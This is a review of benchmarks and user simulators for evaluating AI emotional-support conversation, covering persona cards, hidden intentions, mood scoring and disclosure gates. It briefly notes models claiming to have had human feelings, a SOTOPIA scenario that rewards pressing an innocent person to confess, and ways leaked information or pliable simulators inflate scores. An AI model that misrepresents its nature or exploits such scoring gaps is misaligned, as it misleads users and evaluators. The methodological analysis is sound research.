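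A model's score also depends on its partner. In a scenario about finding a mutual friend, GPT-4 kept asking Llama-2 whether it knew certain people and never got an answer, so both failed. Zhou and colleagues average each model's results over several partners. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), who trained a model on similar tasks in *SOTOPIA-π*, always used GPT-3.5 as the partner. Using the same partner makes comparisons fairer, though it may reward whatever happens to work on GPT-3.5.

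### Everyday requests and sensitive subjects

*Enjoy Your Talk*, by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company SenseTime, covers a wider range of everyday conversation. Its test, EYT-Bench, gives each simulated user an explicit intention, a latent one behind it, and a final one that the user should reach by the end. Before each reply, the tested model has to classify the user's current intentions and emotion in response to a separate prompt. This is close to asking the model what Maya wants. Conversations last up to ten exchanges and end early if the user reports twice in a row that they have reached the goal.

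Some of the profiles are American demographic profiles with 18 attributes, such as age, occupation and personality, and others are paragraphs distilled from long exchanges between users and AI assistants. With the demographic profiles, 11 of the 13 models tested through commercial interfaces brought at least 95% of users to their final intention, so the test barely distinguished between them. With the paragraphs, the rates ranged from about 53% to 89%.

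The models differed even more in how well they identified the latent intention. With the paragraph profiles, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified it 79.9% of the time, while the Doubao Seed and Qwen3.5 models did so 8% to 15% of the time, about what random guessing among the eight categories would give. Most of the models received similar empathy ratings from the judge. However, the correct answers come from the simulated user, and the same Gemini model plays the user and acts as the main judge, even though the paper presents the separation of these roles as a strength.

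CompanionBench lists acute crisis among its 17 scenarios, but the researchers excluded such cases from the published set on ethical grounds, leaving 16. This protects people whose crises might otherwise have been used as test material. It also means that the test doesn't cover the conversations in which a bad reply could do the most harm, and the researchers warn that a high score doesn't certify a model as safe.

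SOTOPIA includes a scenario in which two prisoners talk shortly before one of them faces execution. One has to persuade the other to confess, which could reduce the death sentence to life imprisonment, but the other prisoner believes they are innocent. The persuader scores higher on goal completion if the other confesses, so a model that decides not to press an innocent person would lose points and might not regain them elsewhere.

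### Language, culture and the lean towards distress

| Test | Kind of conversation | What the tested model or helper does not see | Length | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Support between people | The person's problem, emotion and its intensity | 29.8 messages on average | English |
| TEA-Bench | Support with access to tools | The type of user; time and place, unless it looks them up | Up to 15 turns | English |
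| CompanionBench | Companionship, happy or sad | What the user wants, dislikes and has not yet revealed | 20 replies from the model | Chinese and English |
| SOTOPIA | Cooperation, persuasion and bargaining | The other character's goal and secret, and more if they are strangers | Up to 20 turns, shared by both characters | English |
| EYT-Bench | Everyday conversation | The user's latent and final intentions | Up to 10 exchanges | English |

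Liu, Chai and colleagues, who have their own benchmark to promote, complain that earlier multi-turn tests of emotional support are mostly in English and deal only with distress and its relief. The table supports their point about language. The language of a test matters because people differ in what they expect from a friend. Telling someone what to do is a normal way of showing care in some families and cultures but can seem presumptuous in others. A model that has learnt one convention may misread people who follow the other.

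The researchers made the English half of CompanionBench by adapting the Chinese half. They changed names, institutions and customs but kept what they call the psychological structure, which includes what the user wants and what puts them off. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an American in the same situation would typically want something else. The overall rankings in the two languages correlate at 0.951, which is good evidence that the models' relative skill carries over from Chinese to English, but much weaker evidence that it carries over between cultures. Researchers could learn more by starting half of the Chinese-English pairs from conversations in English, or by asking people in each country what they would want in the situation.

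The lean towards distress is easier to correct, and CompanionBench has begun to do so. Hobbies, small joys and idle company make up 15.4% of its cases, and good news can also come up under work or study. One of the ten capabilities it rates is responding well to something positive, which applied in 96 to 190 of the 500 English conversations, depending on the model.

Tests without such moments favour models that treat everybody as if they were suffering. Suppose Maya writes that she has finally got the day shifts she asked for. A model that answers by acknowledging how hard the past few months must have been has misread her, even though that reply works well in most emotional support conversations.

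## Writing the simulated person: profile, goal and hidden intention

After researchers choose a kind of conversation, they have to describe the simulated people who will take part in it. These descriptions also determine what counts as a good reply.

In SAGE, Zhang and colleagues build each simulated user from a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. Every user has the same goal, to have a heart-to-heart talk and feel better for it, but the hidden intention differs from user to user. Below, "card" means the whole document describing a user, including rules for how the person reacts.

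### SAGE's recipe

For each persona, Zhang and colleagues drew three personality keywords, three sample sentences and an age at random from separate pools. They added keywords such as "anger", "suspicion" and "anxiety" to the keyword pool to suit emotional support.

A language model in the role of a screenwriter then fills in the rest. Its prompt includes a worked example with three keywords (extrovert, casual and impatient) and three sentences: two questions about exercise and "Hahaha, it's okay". The resulting character is Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old singing teacher, although nothing in the sentences suggests singing. He works out every day, protects his throat, and reads popular online novels because he is too impatient for the classics. His impatience also affects how he talks. He gets angry when anything gets in the way of solving a problem.

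Next, a theme and a hidden intention are drawn from separate pools. The model writes a background around them that fits the persona, including what the person thought and felt at each stage and the deeper causes of the conflict. It is not allowed to write dialogue or continue the story, so the conversation is not scripted in advance.

Finally, the model writes two sets of reaction rules, which the simulated user consults at every turn. One set covers how the person talks in different moods. The prompt suggests calm for a good mood, impatience and loss for an ordinary one, and irritability or despair for a bad one. Because even the ordinary mood is negative, these people may be hard to talk to before anyone has upset them. The other set, the answer key, lists which replies improve or worsen the person's mood.

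Because the intention comes from a separate pool, Li Jiajun could be an impatient problem-solver who only wants somebody to listen. This combination is a good test because a model that relies only on his manner will offer him solutions. But the model that writes the background has to reconcile his personality with his intention, and may do so by toning down his impatience.

### The hidden intentions

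The simulated users in SAGE have eight kinds of hidden intention, some emotional and some practical. Some users want the other person to listen attentively while they pour out their feelings. Others want deep empathy, not just comfort, or sincere praise for particular things they did. Users with practical intentions may want advice that will solve their problem. In 11 of the 100 scenarios, the user wants to be told that they are not at fault, which rewards a model for saying so even if they are.

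The mix of intentions affects the scores. GPT-4.5-Preview, an OpenAI model, averaged 62.7 overall but 57.1 with the users who wanted a listener. That gap could easily be chance, because each intention has only 12 or 13 users on average. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the users' mood changed after replies that used particular strategies. By this measure, most models were good at praise and poor at practical solutions, so a version of SAGE with more advice-seekers would probably give most models lower scores.

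### Profiles that start from real people

Li Jiajun is invented from start to finish. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoHarbor*, begin with what real people wrote about themselves. Their profiles also have four parts:

- demographics, such as age, gender and occupation
- preferences, which include personality, habits, hobbies and manner of speaking
- counselling matters: the problem, the person's emotional state, their goals and their relationships with the others involved
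- a scenario script, which describes how the person would react to different kinds of reply, much like SAGE's reaction rules.

In EmoHarbor, how a simulated user reacts to a reply depends largely on personality, whereas in SAGE it depends on the hidden intention. Ye and colleagues give the example of two people whose presentations have gone badly. One is a perfectionist, and the other is resilient but frustrated that nobody gave any constructive feedback. If a model tells them both not to be too hard on themselves, the perfectionist may feel that it is making light of their responsibility, while the other may find the remark encouraging.

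The profiles began as questionnaires in which volunteers gave some background and briefly described a problem. The researchers removed identifying details, then used a language model to add detail to the personality, habits, manner of speaking and events. The 100 finished profiles cover 28 occupations, 16 kinds of problem and all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The volunteers supplied fairly little of what is in them, and didn't write the script that determines which replies will work, although Ye and colleagues describe the profiles as real-world. The English version takes people from an existing set of profiles instead of the questionnaires, and gives them problems from ESConv's categories.

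Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *SocialSim*, drew on fuller accounts from PsyQA, a Chinese collection of questions from people seeking psychological support, though they wanted conversations for training a chatbot, not for a test. They left out sensitive topics such as suicide and any description shorter than 65 words. GPT-4 then translated the remaining posts into English and sorted each one into fields, which produced 3,229 personas. Besides the usual details, these record what the person has already tried, whether it helped, and what they now hope for. A test could use these fields to detect when a model overlooks what the person has just said and recommends something that has already failed.

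Posts and questionnaires can supply a stated goal but not a hidden intention, which by definition the person didn't write down. Somebody has to invent the intention, as in SAGE, or ask the person afterwards what they really wanted to hear.

### A complete card and its twin

A full card for Maya could look like this, with all its details invented.

| Part of the card | Maya |
|---|---|
| Seeds | Age 34; conscientious, guarded, dry; "Sorry, only just sat down", "Did you get home all right?", "It's fine, honestly" |
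| Work and habits | Nurse on a surgical ward; arrives early, rarely complains, eats lunch standing up |
| Hobbies | Swimming, growing tomatoes on her balcony, watching quiz shows with her sister over the phone |
| Way of speaking | Short messages; facts before feelings; jokes when she is upset |
| Background | Dana began calling in sick in April. Maya was glad to help at first and has now covered eleven shifts. The last one, on Sunday, made her miss her nephew's birthday. |
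| Already tried | She spoke to Dana, who cried. They agreed to swap two shifts, and Dana missed both. |
| Current state | Maya has decided to see the manager, and the meeting is at nine tomorrow. |
| Opening message | "A colleague keeps calling in sick and I've covered eleven of her shifts since spring. Should I go to the manager?" |

The rest of the card depends on the hidden intention:

| Part of the card | Maya who wants to be heard | Maya who wants practical help |
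|---|---|---|
| Hidden intention | She wants somebody to take in how worn out she is. | She wants something she can use at nine tomorrow. |
| Replies that raise her score | Noticing what the shifts have cost her; asking about a particular night | Suggesting what to bring; helping her decide what to ask for |
| Replies that lower it | A plan; an early defence of Dana | Repeated questions about her feelings; advice to talk to Dana |
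| A hint she may drop | "I was still in my coat at midnight on Sunday." | "He'll want dates, knowing him." |

So only the first Maya should be pleased if the model asks about Sunday's shift, and only the second if it suggests that she list the eleven dates. Neither should react much if the model writes that she has done nothing wrong and deserves a rest. But a third Maya, given the wish from SAGE to hear that she isn't at fault, would be delighted by that reply, even though the model needed no insight to write it.

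Both Mayas have the meeting at nine, so a difference in their scores can't come from only one of them having a deadline. SAGE's method wouldn't produce such a pair by itself. It gives the model the hidden intention before the model writes the background, so a new intention would also change the background. Researchers who want a matched pair should write one background and opening message for both users first, then add each user's intention and reaction rules.

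### What more detail changes

Ye and colleagues tested whether their long profiles made simulated users more human-like. Judges compared conversations by users with full profiles against conversations by users with simple ones, which contained only basic demographics and counselling matters. They either picked the more human-like conversation or called a tie. They picked the full-profile conversation 64% of the time, or in about 32 of 50 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 76%. Detail probably does make the users more lifelike, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The simple profiles lacked personality, preferences and script, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered, or whether more lifelike users rank the tested models more accurately.

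A simulated person's personality can shift from the written profile once the conversation starts. In *From Personas to Talks*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) expanded 1,000 one-line character descriptions with demographics and personality traits, and had language models write support conversations for the characters. They then estimated the characters' personalities from the conversations and compared these with the originals. Four of the six traits had similar distributions before and after, but the characters became more emotional and less extraverted. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the characters were discussing their troubles, which seems reasonable. Still, a researcher who writes a cheerful extravert having a bad week may get a gloomy character much like the others. Leaving personality out was worse, because characters without a predefined persona resembled each other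 more.

Giving the seeker a personality also changed how the helper behaved in these synthetic conversations. When GPT-4o-mini continued conversations from ESConv, adding scores for the seeker's personality and communication style raised the share of questions among the helper's strategies from 16% to 27% and lowered the share of remarks about the helper's own experience from 11% to 3%. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions hardly changed. Student raters slightly preferred the conversations with personality, by 39% to 34% with the rest tied, but they read only 50 pairs.

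These results carry over poorly to tests like SAGE, where the tested model has to discover the personality of a simulated user like Maya. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that both sides of their conversations had all the information, so the helper could adapt to a personality it had been given.

A different approach is to describe how a person writes using features a program can count. In *Back in Style* (2026), Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues at the business communications company Dialpad argue that a label such as "anxious" leaves the model to guess what an anxious person's messages look like. They wrote profiles for eight types of customer and set eight features in each to none, low, medium or high: questions, message length, hedging, politeness, fillers such as "um", capital letters, abbreviations such as "lol", and positive tone. Their original profile for the Anxious Inquirer lists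 adjectives like "hesitant" and "apologetic" with some sample phrases. The new one specifies high levels of hedging, politeness and questions, and medium-length messages.

They compared the two kinds of card in customer-service conversations, using two measures that don't need a judge model. The first is the probability that two conversations by the same customer type are more alike in spelling and wording than two by different types. A value of 0.5 means the types can't be told apart, and 1 means they always can. The second is the rank correlation between the specified and observed rates, which is 1 if ranking the customers by how much they hedge gives the same order as the specified rates.

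| Model playing the customer | Telling customers apart: adjectives | Telling customers apart: rates | Following the card: adjectives | Following the card: rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.153 | 0.573 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Six of the ten model configurations improved on both measures, while Google's Gemini and Gemma models barely changed. A better card therefore doesn't help much if the model doesn't follow it. Even the best value, 0.670, leaves a lot of overlap between customer types. Most models wrote the chatty customer and the rambling storyteller in much the same way, and types defined mainly by what they don't do, such as the busy multitasker, still scored close to chance.

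The rates don't account for all of the improvement either. The new cards also contain a backstory, numerical settings for things like anxiety and certainty, and a list of dos and don'ts to stop the model from sounding like an assistant. When Konnelly and colleagues removed the dos and don'ts for GPT-5 mini and scored the conversations again, about two thirds of the gain in telling customers apart disappeared, along with about 30% of the gain in following the card. The rest of each gain could come from the rates or from the other additions.

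A model can also follow the rates without sounding natural. Politeness turned into repeated use of "Thank you so much!", and hesitation into an "um" at the start of a sentence. For Maya, it would make sense to define "dry" as short messages with no exclamation marks and few emotion words, then read some of the conversations to see whether she still sounds like a person.

### Stereotypes

A model that has to build a person from a few keywords will tend to add whatever usually goes with them. Real accounts also leave gaps to fill. Of the 1,155 personas that Wu and colleagues extracted from ESConv, only 417 included a gender. Chen and colleagues let GPT-4 make reasonable guesses about missing details, such as an occupation from a list of common ones, and then reviewed the personas by hand. A reviewer can correct an implausible guess but may miss a plausible one that recurs across hundreds of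 personas. Maya, a conscientious nurse who is a woman, is the sort of character a model would come up with. A persona bank can also exclude people deliberately, as SocialSim's does with anyone aged 60 or older.

Stereotypes also make the test easier, because a tested model can guess the hidden intention from the job if most of the nurses want to be heard and most of the engineers want advice. SAGE reduces this risk by drawing intentions separately from personas. When profiles come from real accounts, who a person is and what they want may really be linked, and breaking that link would make the profiles less realistic. Researchers could at least measure the problem by checking how well a model can guess each intention from the demographics alone.

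### Intentions that show too early

Maya's opening message can also reveal her hidden intention. The model that writes it has that intention in its instructions, so it could easily begin with "I just need to get this off my chest." Chen and colleagues measured how closely each message in their synthetic conversations matched the seeker's persona. The match was weak in the greeting, rose quickly and then levelled off, so the messages revealed much of the persona early on.

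Human readers could also check for such leaks by guessing each simulated user's intention from the opening message alone. With eight equally common intentions, random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time, so a much higher rate would mean the openings reveal too much. The simplest remedy is to write the opening message before adding the intention, as on Maya's card.

Information can also leak through the tested model's instructions. In EmoHarbor, these end with a placeholder for the user's personal information. Ye and colleagues say the tested model sees only the visible conversation, so the placeholder may contain little or nothing. If it held the full profile, including the goals and script, the test would measure how well a model follows a description of a person rather than whether it can work out what that person wants.

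### Rules that decide the score in advance

Reaction rules hold every tested model to the same standard, and without them a simulated user might be happy with any polite reply. But in SAGE, a language model writes the rules before the conversation starts, and the simulated user then has to judge replies by them. If Maya's rules list advice as something that lowers her score, even advice that a real nurse would be grateful for will probably lower it.

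Rules that apply to every simulated user cause a different problem. In EmoHarbor, the instructions for generating the user's private thoughts include sample complaints, such as that a reply is too wordy, uses jargon or has bullet points. Ye and colleagues label these as examples for understanding only, but every user gets the same ones, whatever their profile. An engineer who would have liked a list may complain about it instead, which weakens a test of whether support fits the individual.

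Konnelly and colleagues put some of their reaction rules into numbers. On the Anxious Inquirer's card, a vague answer is a trigger of strength 4, an obstructive policy is a trigger of strength 5, and a negative moment counts one and a half times as much as a positive one. These numbers are no more accurate than prose, but researchers can easily change them and see whether the ranking of the tested models changes. With prose rules, researchers could have a second model or, better still, nurses write a new set for the same card, and then run the test again.

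The wording of a rule also matters. "Her score falls when she gets a plan" leaves the simulated user almost nothing to judge. "Her score falls when a reply treats her exhaustion as a scheduling problem" still penalizes the five-step plan, but a model that first asks about Sunday and then offers one useful suggestion could still score well.

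## Simulating feelings and replies turn by turn

Once researchers have written Maya's card, a model uses it to simulate how she feels and what she writes back after each reply from the tested model. In SAGE, one language model simulates both in two steps. EmoHarbor divides the work among three agents, and some newer simulators learn to do it from records of real conversations.

### SAGE's two steps

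The first step updates the user's mood. Zhang and colleagues write it as a function, shown here with slightly simplified symbols:

(eₜ, hₜ) = f_emo(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

S is the simulated user, meaning the card together with the language model that plays the part. The conversation so far is c, the emotion score is e, and t counts the turns. The function takes the conversation and the old score, and returns a new score and some private thoughts, h. The second step uses these to produce the user's next message, a, along with further thoughts about how to answer, k:

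(aₜ, kₜ) = f_reply(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ, hₜ)

Despite the notation, each function is a long prompt to a language model, and the only arithmetic is an addition. The first prompt has the model answer five questions in order:

1. What is the reply trying to express, and which parts of it suit the user or don't?
2. Does it serve the purpose of the conversation and the hidden intention, and if not, why not?
3. What goes through the user's mind, given their personality, reaction rules and current score?
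4. How does the user feel about the reply?
5. By how much does the score change, from −10 to +10?

SAGE adds the change to the old score and checks which of five bands the total falls into. The user enjoys the conversation from 70 up to 100, has no particular feelings about it from 40 up to 70, and is unhappy with it from 10 up to 40. The user leaves when the score reaches 100 or falls below 10.

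Zhang and colleagues define the score as a mix of the user's mood and engagement in the conversation, so Maya could be at 90 and still be exhausted. The score differs from the ratings in ESConv, which record how intense a person's distress is.

In the second step, the model receives the answers to the first four questions and the new band. It chooses an attitude (positive, neutral or negative), then an aim, then a tone, and finally writes the message. The prompt includes instructions to write short messages about specific events and limits on what the user may reveal.

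Suppose Maya wants to be heard, her score is 50, and she receives the five-step plan. The model might write that the reply is meant to prepare her for the meeting but misses her intention because it ignores how tired she is. It might describe her as thinking that she knows how to book a meeting, and feeling brushed off. It then lowers her score by 7, to 43. This is still in the neutral band, so the second step has to combine a neutral mood with an irritated thought. The instructions require the model to distinguish the user's running mood from the feeling about the latest reply and to use both, so that a user at 85, for example, can dislike one remark without turning hostile.

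Because the score influences the next message, small differences in scoring can grow. If Maya's score drops by 3, she stays neutral at 40. If it drops by 4, the model playing her is told to give relatively negative feedback, and the tested model then has to deal with a colder Maya.

### Starting score and stopping rules

Maya's invented score started at 50, but users in SAGE seem to start lower. In Zhang and colleagues' published example, the score at the opening message is 40. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), which also uses SAGE's benchmark, gives the same starting score.

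A score of 40 is the lowest in the neutral band, so losing a single point makes the user unhappy. Each reply can change the score by at most 10 points, so it takes at least three replies to go from 40 to 70, where the user starts to enjoy the conversation, and at least six to reach 100. Driving the user away from a score of 40 takes at least four replies.

The stopping rules vary slightly between papers. SAGE's prompt has the user leave when the emotion score falls below 10, while *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* sets the threshold at 9. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses SAGE's simulated users to train a model and mentions 0 as an example threshold. Its main description gives a maximum of ten turns, but its list of settings gives a fixed eight.

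The number of turns probably matters more than the threshold. To get from 40 to 100, a model has to gain an average of 6 points per reply if it has ten replies, and 7.5 if it has eight. A shorter conversation puts a model that wins people over slowly at a disadvantage, so scores from two implementations may not be comparable if they allow different numbers of turns.

### Four replies to one lonely user

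The published example features the user who finds that something is missing at social events. The user's opening message also asks whether the other person has ever felt that way. The four models answer it in separate conversations, each starting at 40. The table gives the length of each reply in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Model | Tokens | Change in score | The user's next message |
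|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Latest | 71 | +10 | Agrees that the emptiness is obvious, and asks again whether the model has ever felt like that |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 207 | −10 | Calls the analogy impressive but wants more, and mentions coming home to an empty house |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72 | −5 | Doubts the advice, and says the emptiness gets stronger after each event |
| o3 | 320 | +5 | Describes a painful blind date, and wants to find someone who truly understands |

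Reply length doesn't explain these changes, which differ by 15 points between the two short replies and by 15 between the two long ones. DeepSeek-R1's 5-point loss and Gemini's 10-point loss both put the user in the unhappy band, so the bands make the losses look more alike than they are. GPT-4o-Latest's 10-point gain leaves the user in the neutral band.

The user also didn't always reveal more to the models that scored higher. GPT-4o-Latest earned the most points possible, but the user repeated the question and told it little that was new. The user told Gemini about the empty house even though Gemini lost the most points possible.

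Gemini was also the only one of the four to mention being an AI that doesn't attend events as people do. DeepSeek-R1 claimed to have had a similar feeling, and o3 said it knew the feeling. The user objected to Gemini's analogy, not to its admission, but one reply isn't enough to tell which of them lowered its score. Researchers could find out by adding the same admission to all four replies and scoring them again.

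### EmoHarbor's thinker, talker and evaluator

Ye and colleagues also separate the user's feelings from the user's messages, but they have a third agent do the scoring. After each reply, the thinker writes down how the user interprets it, how the user feels, and what the user now wants from the conversation. The talker turns this into a message. After the conversation, the evaluator reads everything and rates the support from the user's point of view.

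| Agent | What it sees | Model | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinker | Profile, conversation and earlier private states | GPT-4o | 0.1 |
| Talker | The same, plus the newest private state | GPT-4o | 0.7 |
| Evaluator | Profile, whole conversation and all private states | Qwen3-235B | 0.0 |
| Tested model | The conversation only | Varies | 0.7 |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Ye and colleagues set it low for the thinker so that the user's reactions are focused and consistent, and higher for the talker so that the messages sound natural. They set it to 0 for the evaluator, which should therefore give the same transcript almost the same ratings every time. A second run of the same scenario can still end differently, because the talker and the tested model will word things differently.

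A conversation lasts at most 15 turns. The user can leave earlier by writing something like "That's all" or "I don't want to continue". No running score ends the conversation, so an unhappy user stays until the talker writes a goodbye.

Rating the conversation only at the end lets researchers give a finished EmoHarbor transcript to a different evaluator and see whether the ratings change. In SAGE, a different scorer would also have changed the user's later messages, so rescoring an old transcript shows only part of the effect of switching scorers.

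But the evaluator is the user only in a weak sense. It is a model from one company, reading an account by another company's model of what an imaginary person felt. If GPT-4o's thinker misreads a reply as cold, the evaluator's input includes that misreading when it rates the conversation.

Ye and colleagues compared this design with a single agent that wrote the user's messages without a thinker. Human judges looked at 50 sampled dialogues and more often rated the version with the thinker as more human-like. This is a reason to have the model think before it replies, though the thinking may not need a separate agent, since SAGE uses one model for both.

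### Why the two sides need separate information

EmoHarbor keeps two records of every conversation. The tested model's record contains only the messages. The user's record also contains the private states, and only the user's agents can read it.

Without this separation, a successful conversation would show very little about the helper's social understanding. Suppose one model writes both sides of Maya's conversation from her full card. Its helper could ask about Sunday night in the first reply, before she has mentioned it, and she would feel understood. The helper would seem insightful, although the model already had the answer from her card. The same thing can happen less obviously. A helper that has access to Maya's intention may never mention a hidden fact but still choose questions that lead straight to what she wants.

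A conversation written this way also avoids the hard part of the task, because neither side has any reason to misunderstand the other if both know everything. A real helper has to guess, notice that the guess was wrong, and recover.

*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation when training a model with simulated users. The model receives the conversation, but only the simulator has the labels for the user's need and manner. Any improvement therefore has to come from how the model handles the conversation. The simulator also stays fixed during training, because if it changed along with the model, a higher score might only mean that the simulated users had become easier to please.

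The boundary should work in both directions. Many current models reason privately before they reply, and the simulated user shouldn't see that reasoning. If Maya could read the model's private note "she seems exhausted and wants to be heard", the model might earn points for an insight it left out of its reply.

Separate records can't remove habits that the two sides share. When DeepSeek-V3 is both the simulated user and the tested model, this shared style may raise its score. SAGE showed no obvious advantage of this kind. With DeepSeek-V3 as the user, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 37.6 and ranked 12th of 18.

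### Training with simulated states of mind

Showing the helper the user's state of mind can be useful for training, as opposed to testing. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. At each turn, the system updates a description of the user's state and writes the user's message from it. A helper called the Oracle is given the same description and writes a reply. The researchers then train an ordinary model on the Oracle's replies without showing it the description. In Maya's case, this model would be trained on her question about the manager and a reply from a helper that had been told she wanted to be heard. Over many such examples, it can learn which visible clues go with which replies.

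One part of the description records unresolved goals, the history of trust and a summary of the interaction. Another stores things that change slowly, such as values and constraints, and a third stores passing moods, worries and judgements. Separate fields can record that Maya trusts the model more even as her mood gets worse, which a single score can't. Wang, Zhou and colleagues state that these fields are control variables for the simulator, not measurements of a real person's mind.

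After training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gained 33.4 percentage points on a test of writing replies that follow a user's preferences and 13.0 points on one kind of question in BigToM, a set of theory-of-mind stories. Llama-3.1-8B also improved on the story tests, but OLMo-3-7B got worse on both of its BigToM tasks.

Training based on conversations often improved story answers here, roughly the reverse of Gong and colleagues' experiment, in which better story skills did little for conversation. But the training material also included question-and-answer examples about the simulated users, so the conversations may not account for all of the improvement. None of these results shows that the simulated minds were realistic, because an unrealistic user can still provide useful practice.

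Other researchers train the simulator itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe HumanLM, which uses reinforcement learning to bring a simulator's mental states and responses closer to those of real users. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), Naous, Boutilier and colleagues train simulators on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Before each message, their simulator writes a short evaluation of the assistant's last answer. It records a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, whether the user will criticise, praise or do neither, and a brief summary of any feedback.

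The logs contain what people typed but not what they thought, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate the evaluations afterwards. It produced 238,636 of them and labelled 84.6% of the reactions neutral, 14.2% critical and 1.3% praise. Real users evidently seldom tell a chatbot what they think of its answers, so much of what Gemini wrote is guesswork.

Naous and colleagues then tested the simulators on 4,000 conversations they had set aside. They scored how well each simulator criticised the assistant at the same points as the real user, with 100 for a perfect match. They also checked whether its ratings ranked answers in the same order as Gemini's. Finally, they scored how closely the style of its messages matched that of real ones, with 1 for identical statistics.

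| Simulator based on Gemma 3 | Criticises when users do | Agreement on ratings | Similarity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, prompted | 67.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 12B, trained on messages only | 74.4 | none produced | 0.77 |
| 12B, trained with evaluations | 73.0 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 27B, prompted | 72.4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 27B, trained on messages only | 73.8 | none produced | 0.86 |
| 27B, trained with evaluations | 69.9 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

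Training on real messages clearly makes a simulator write more like real users. The written evaluations add less. They improve the style of the 12B model but not the 27B model, and both models match users' criticism slightly less well with them. The 27B model does worse on that measure than its prompted version, although Naous and colleagues describe the trained simulators as better in every respect. The main benefit of the evaluations is a rating at every turn. The researchers used these ratings to train an assistant with less than half the computing power that a separate judge model would have required.

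Most people in the WildChat logs want help with a task, such as fixing a browser extension, so a simulator trained on those logs may not react to sympathy as Maya would. To train a simulator for emotional support in this way, researchers would need conversations in which people seek comfort, preferably with the users' own ratings.

### What the private thoughts are evidence of

In SAGE, the model writes private thoughts and then a number for the change in the score. The thoughts make the score easier to trust because they seem to give the reason for it, but no rule converts "she feels brushed off" into −7, and the model could write −4 after the same text. Wang, Ma and colleagues overstate this process when they call each change "deterministically derived" through reasoning steps, since only adding the change to the score is deterministic.

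In SAGE, the model writes the thoughts before the number in the same output, so it can use them when it chooses the number. If the thoughts came afterwards, they could only justify a choice the model had already made. But even when they come first, the number may depend on something that isn't in the thoughts. For example, the model might mark down any reply with a numbered list and explain each low score as a lack of warmth.

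Zhang and colleagues showed four annotators the thoughts and predicted changes for 100 points in conversations. On average, the annotators judged them reasonable 89.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the thoughts are plausible, but they could still be the wrong explanation.

Ye and colleagues provide evidence that private states contain useful information. They had 50 people talk to language models and rate the conversations, which produced 183 usable dialogues, and measured how well a judge model's ratings correlated with the people's. When Qwen3-235B rated whether the tested model had adapted its strategy to the user, the correlation was 0.22 with only the conversation, 0.40 with the profile added, and 0.46 with the private states added as well. The private states did not improve the correlation on safety. They therefore seem to help a judge with the more personal questions, although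 the profile accounts for most of the improvement on adaptation.

The way researchers obtain thoughts for training can also show in the thoughts themselves. In an example from Naous and colleagues, a thought that should come before the user's next message begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error", but the user reports that error only in the message that follows. The thought is also in the third person, although it is supposed to be the user's own. It reads like a comment from somebody who has already seen the whole log, as Gemini had when it wrote the training examples.

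Researchers could edit the thoughts to test whether they affect the score. They could keep Maya's card and the five-step plan the same, replace "she feels brushed off" with "she feels relieved", and have the model fill in the change again. If it still gives about −7, the thoughts had little effect on the score. They could also keep the content of a reply but turn its list into ordinary sentences. If the score rises by 6 points but the thoughts mention only warmth for both versions, the layout affected the score without appearing in the explanation.

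Thoughts that fail these tests would still be useful for finding mistakes. If the version of Maya who wants to be heard complains in her private thoughts that nobody has given her a plan, the model has not followed her card, and researchers can discard that run regardless of its score.

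## Controlling what the simulated person reveals

SAGE's lonely user confided in Gemini right after reacting badly to one of its replies. Real people sometimes open up to a clumsy listener too, but if a simulated user always does, a model can get the whole story without listening well. Suppose Maya answers every question in full. A model that asks what happened, how many shifts she covered and what she missed will learn about her nephew's birthday within a few turns, and can then say something that sounds perceptive. Such a test rewards asking many questions, whether or not the model has made Maya want to answer them.

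Simulated customers in service tests are similarly over-cooperative. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, try to fix this with a disclosure gate, a set of rules that limit what the simulated user may reveal based on how the tested model has behaved. The gate is part of the simulator used in CompanionBench, whose own paper describes it only briefly.

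### Five levels of trust

Every profile includes a list of things the user might say. Each item is labeled by depth as surface (facts), middle (feelings), or core (whatever makes the person most vulnerable). It also lists the level of trust required before the user will share it and a guard, which is how the user avoids the subject until that trust is reached. The published example is a woman whose parents keep pressing her to go to matchmaking meetings.

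| What she might say | Depth | Level required | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents keep pushing her to meet people | Surface | 0: the opening | None |
| She would like a partner but won't admit it | Middle | 2: feels heard | Laughs it off |
| Her last partner left her, and she isn't over it | Middle | 3: feels safe | Plays it down |
| She fears that she isn't good enough and will end up alone | Core | 4: trusts deeply | Talks in the abstract |

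Level 1 means the subject has come up naturally or the model has asked about it. Levels 0 and 1 allow only surface material, levels 2 and 3 add the middle depth, and level 4 adds the core. She doesn't have to reveal everything a level allows. The core item in this profile is also marked as one that may never come out.

Each reply from the tested model falls into one of eight classes:

| What the reply does | Effect on the level |
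|---|---|
| Accurately names what she said or feels | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Keeps this up, without judging or pushing an agenda | Rises from 2 to 3 |
| Stays with a painful disclosure without avoiding it, fixing it or lecturing | Rises from 3 to 4 |
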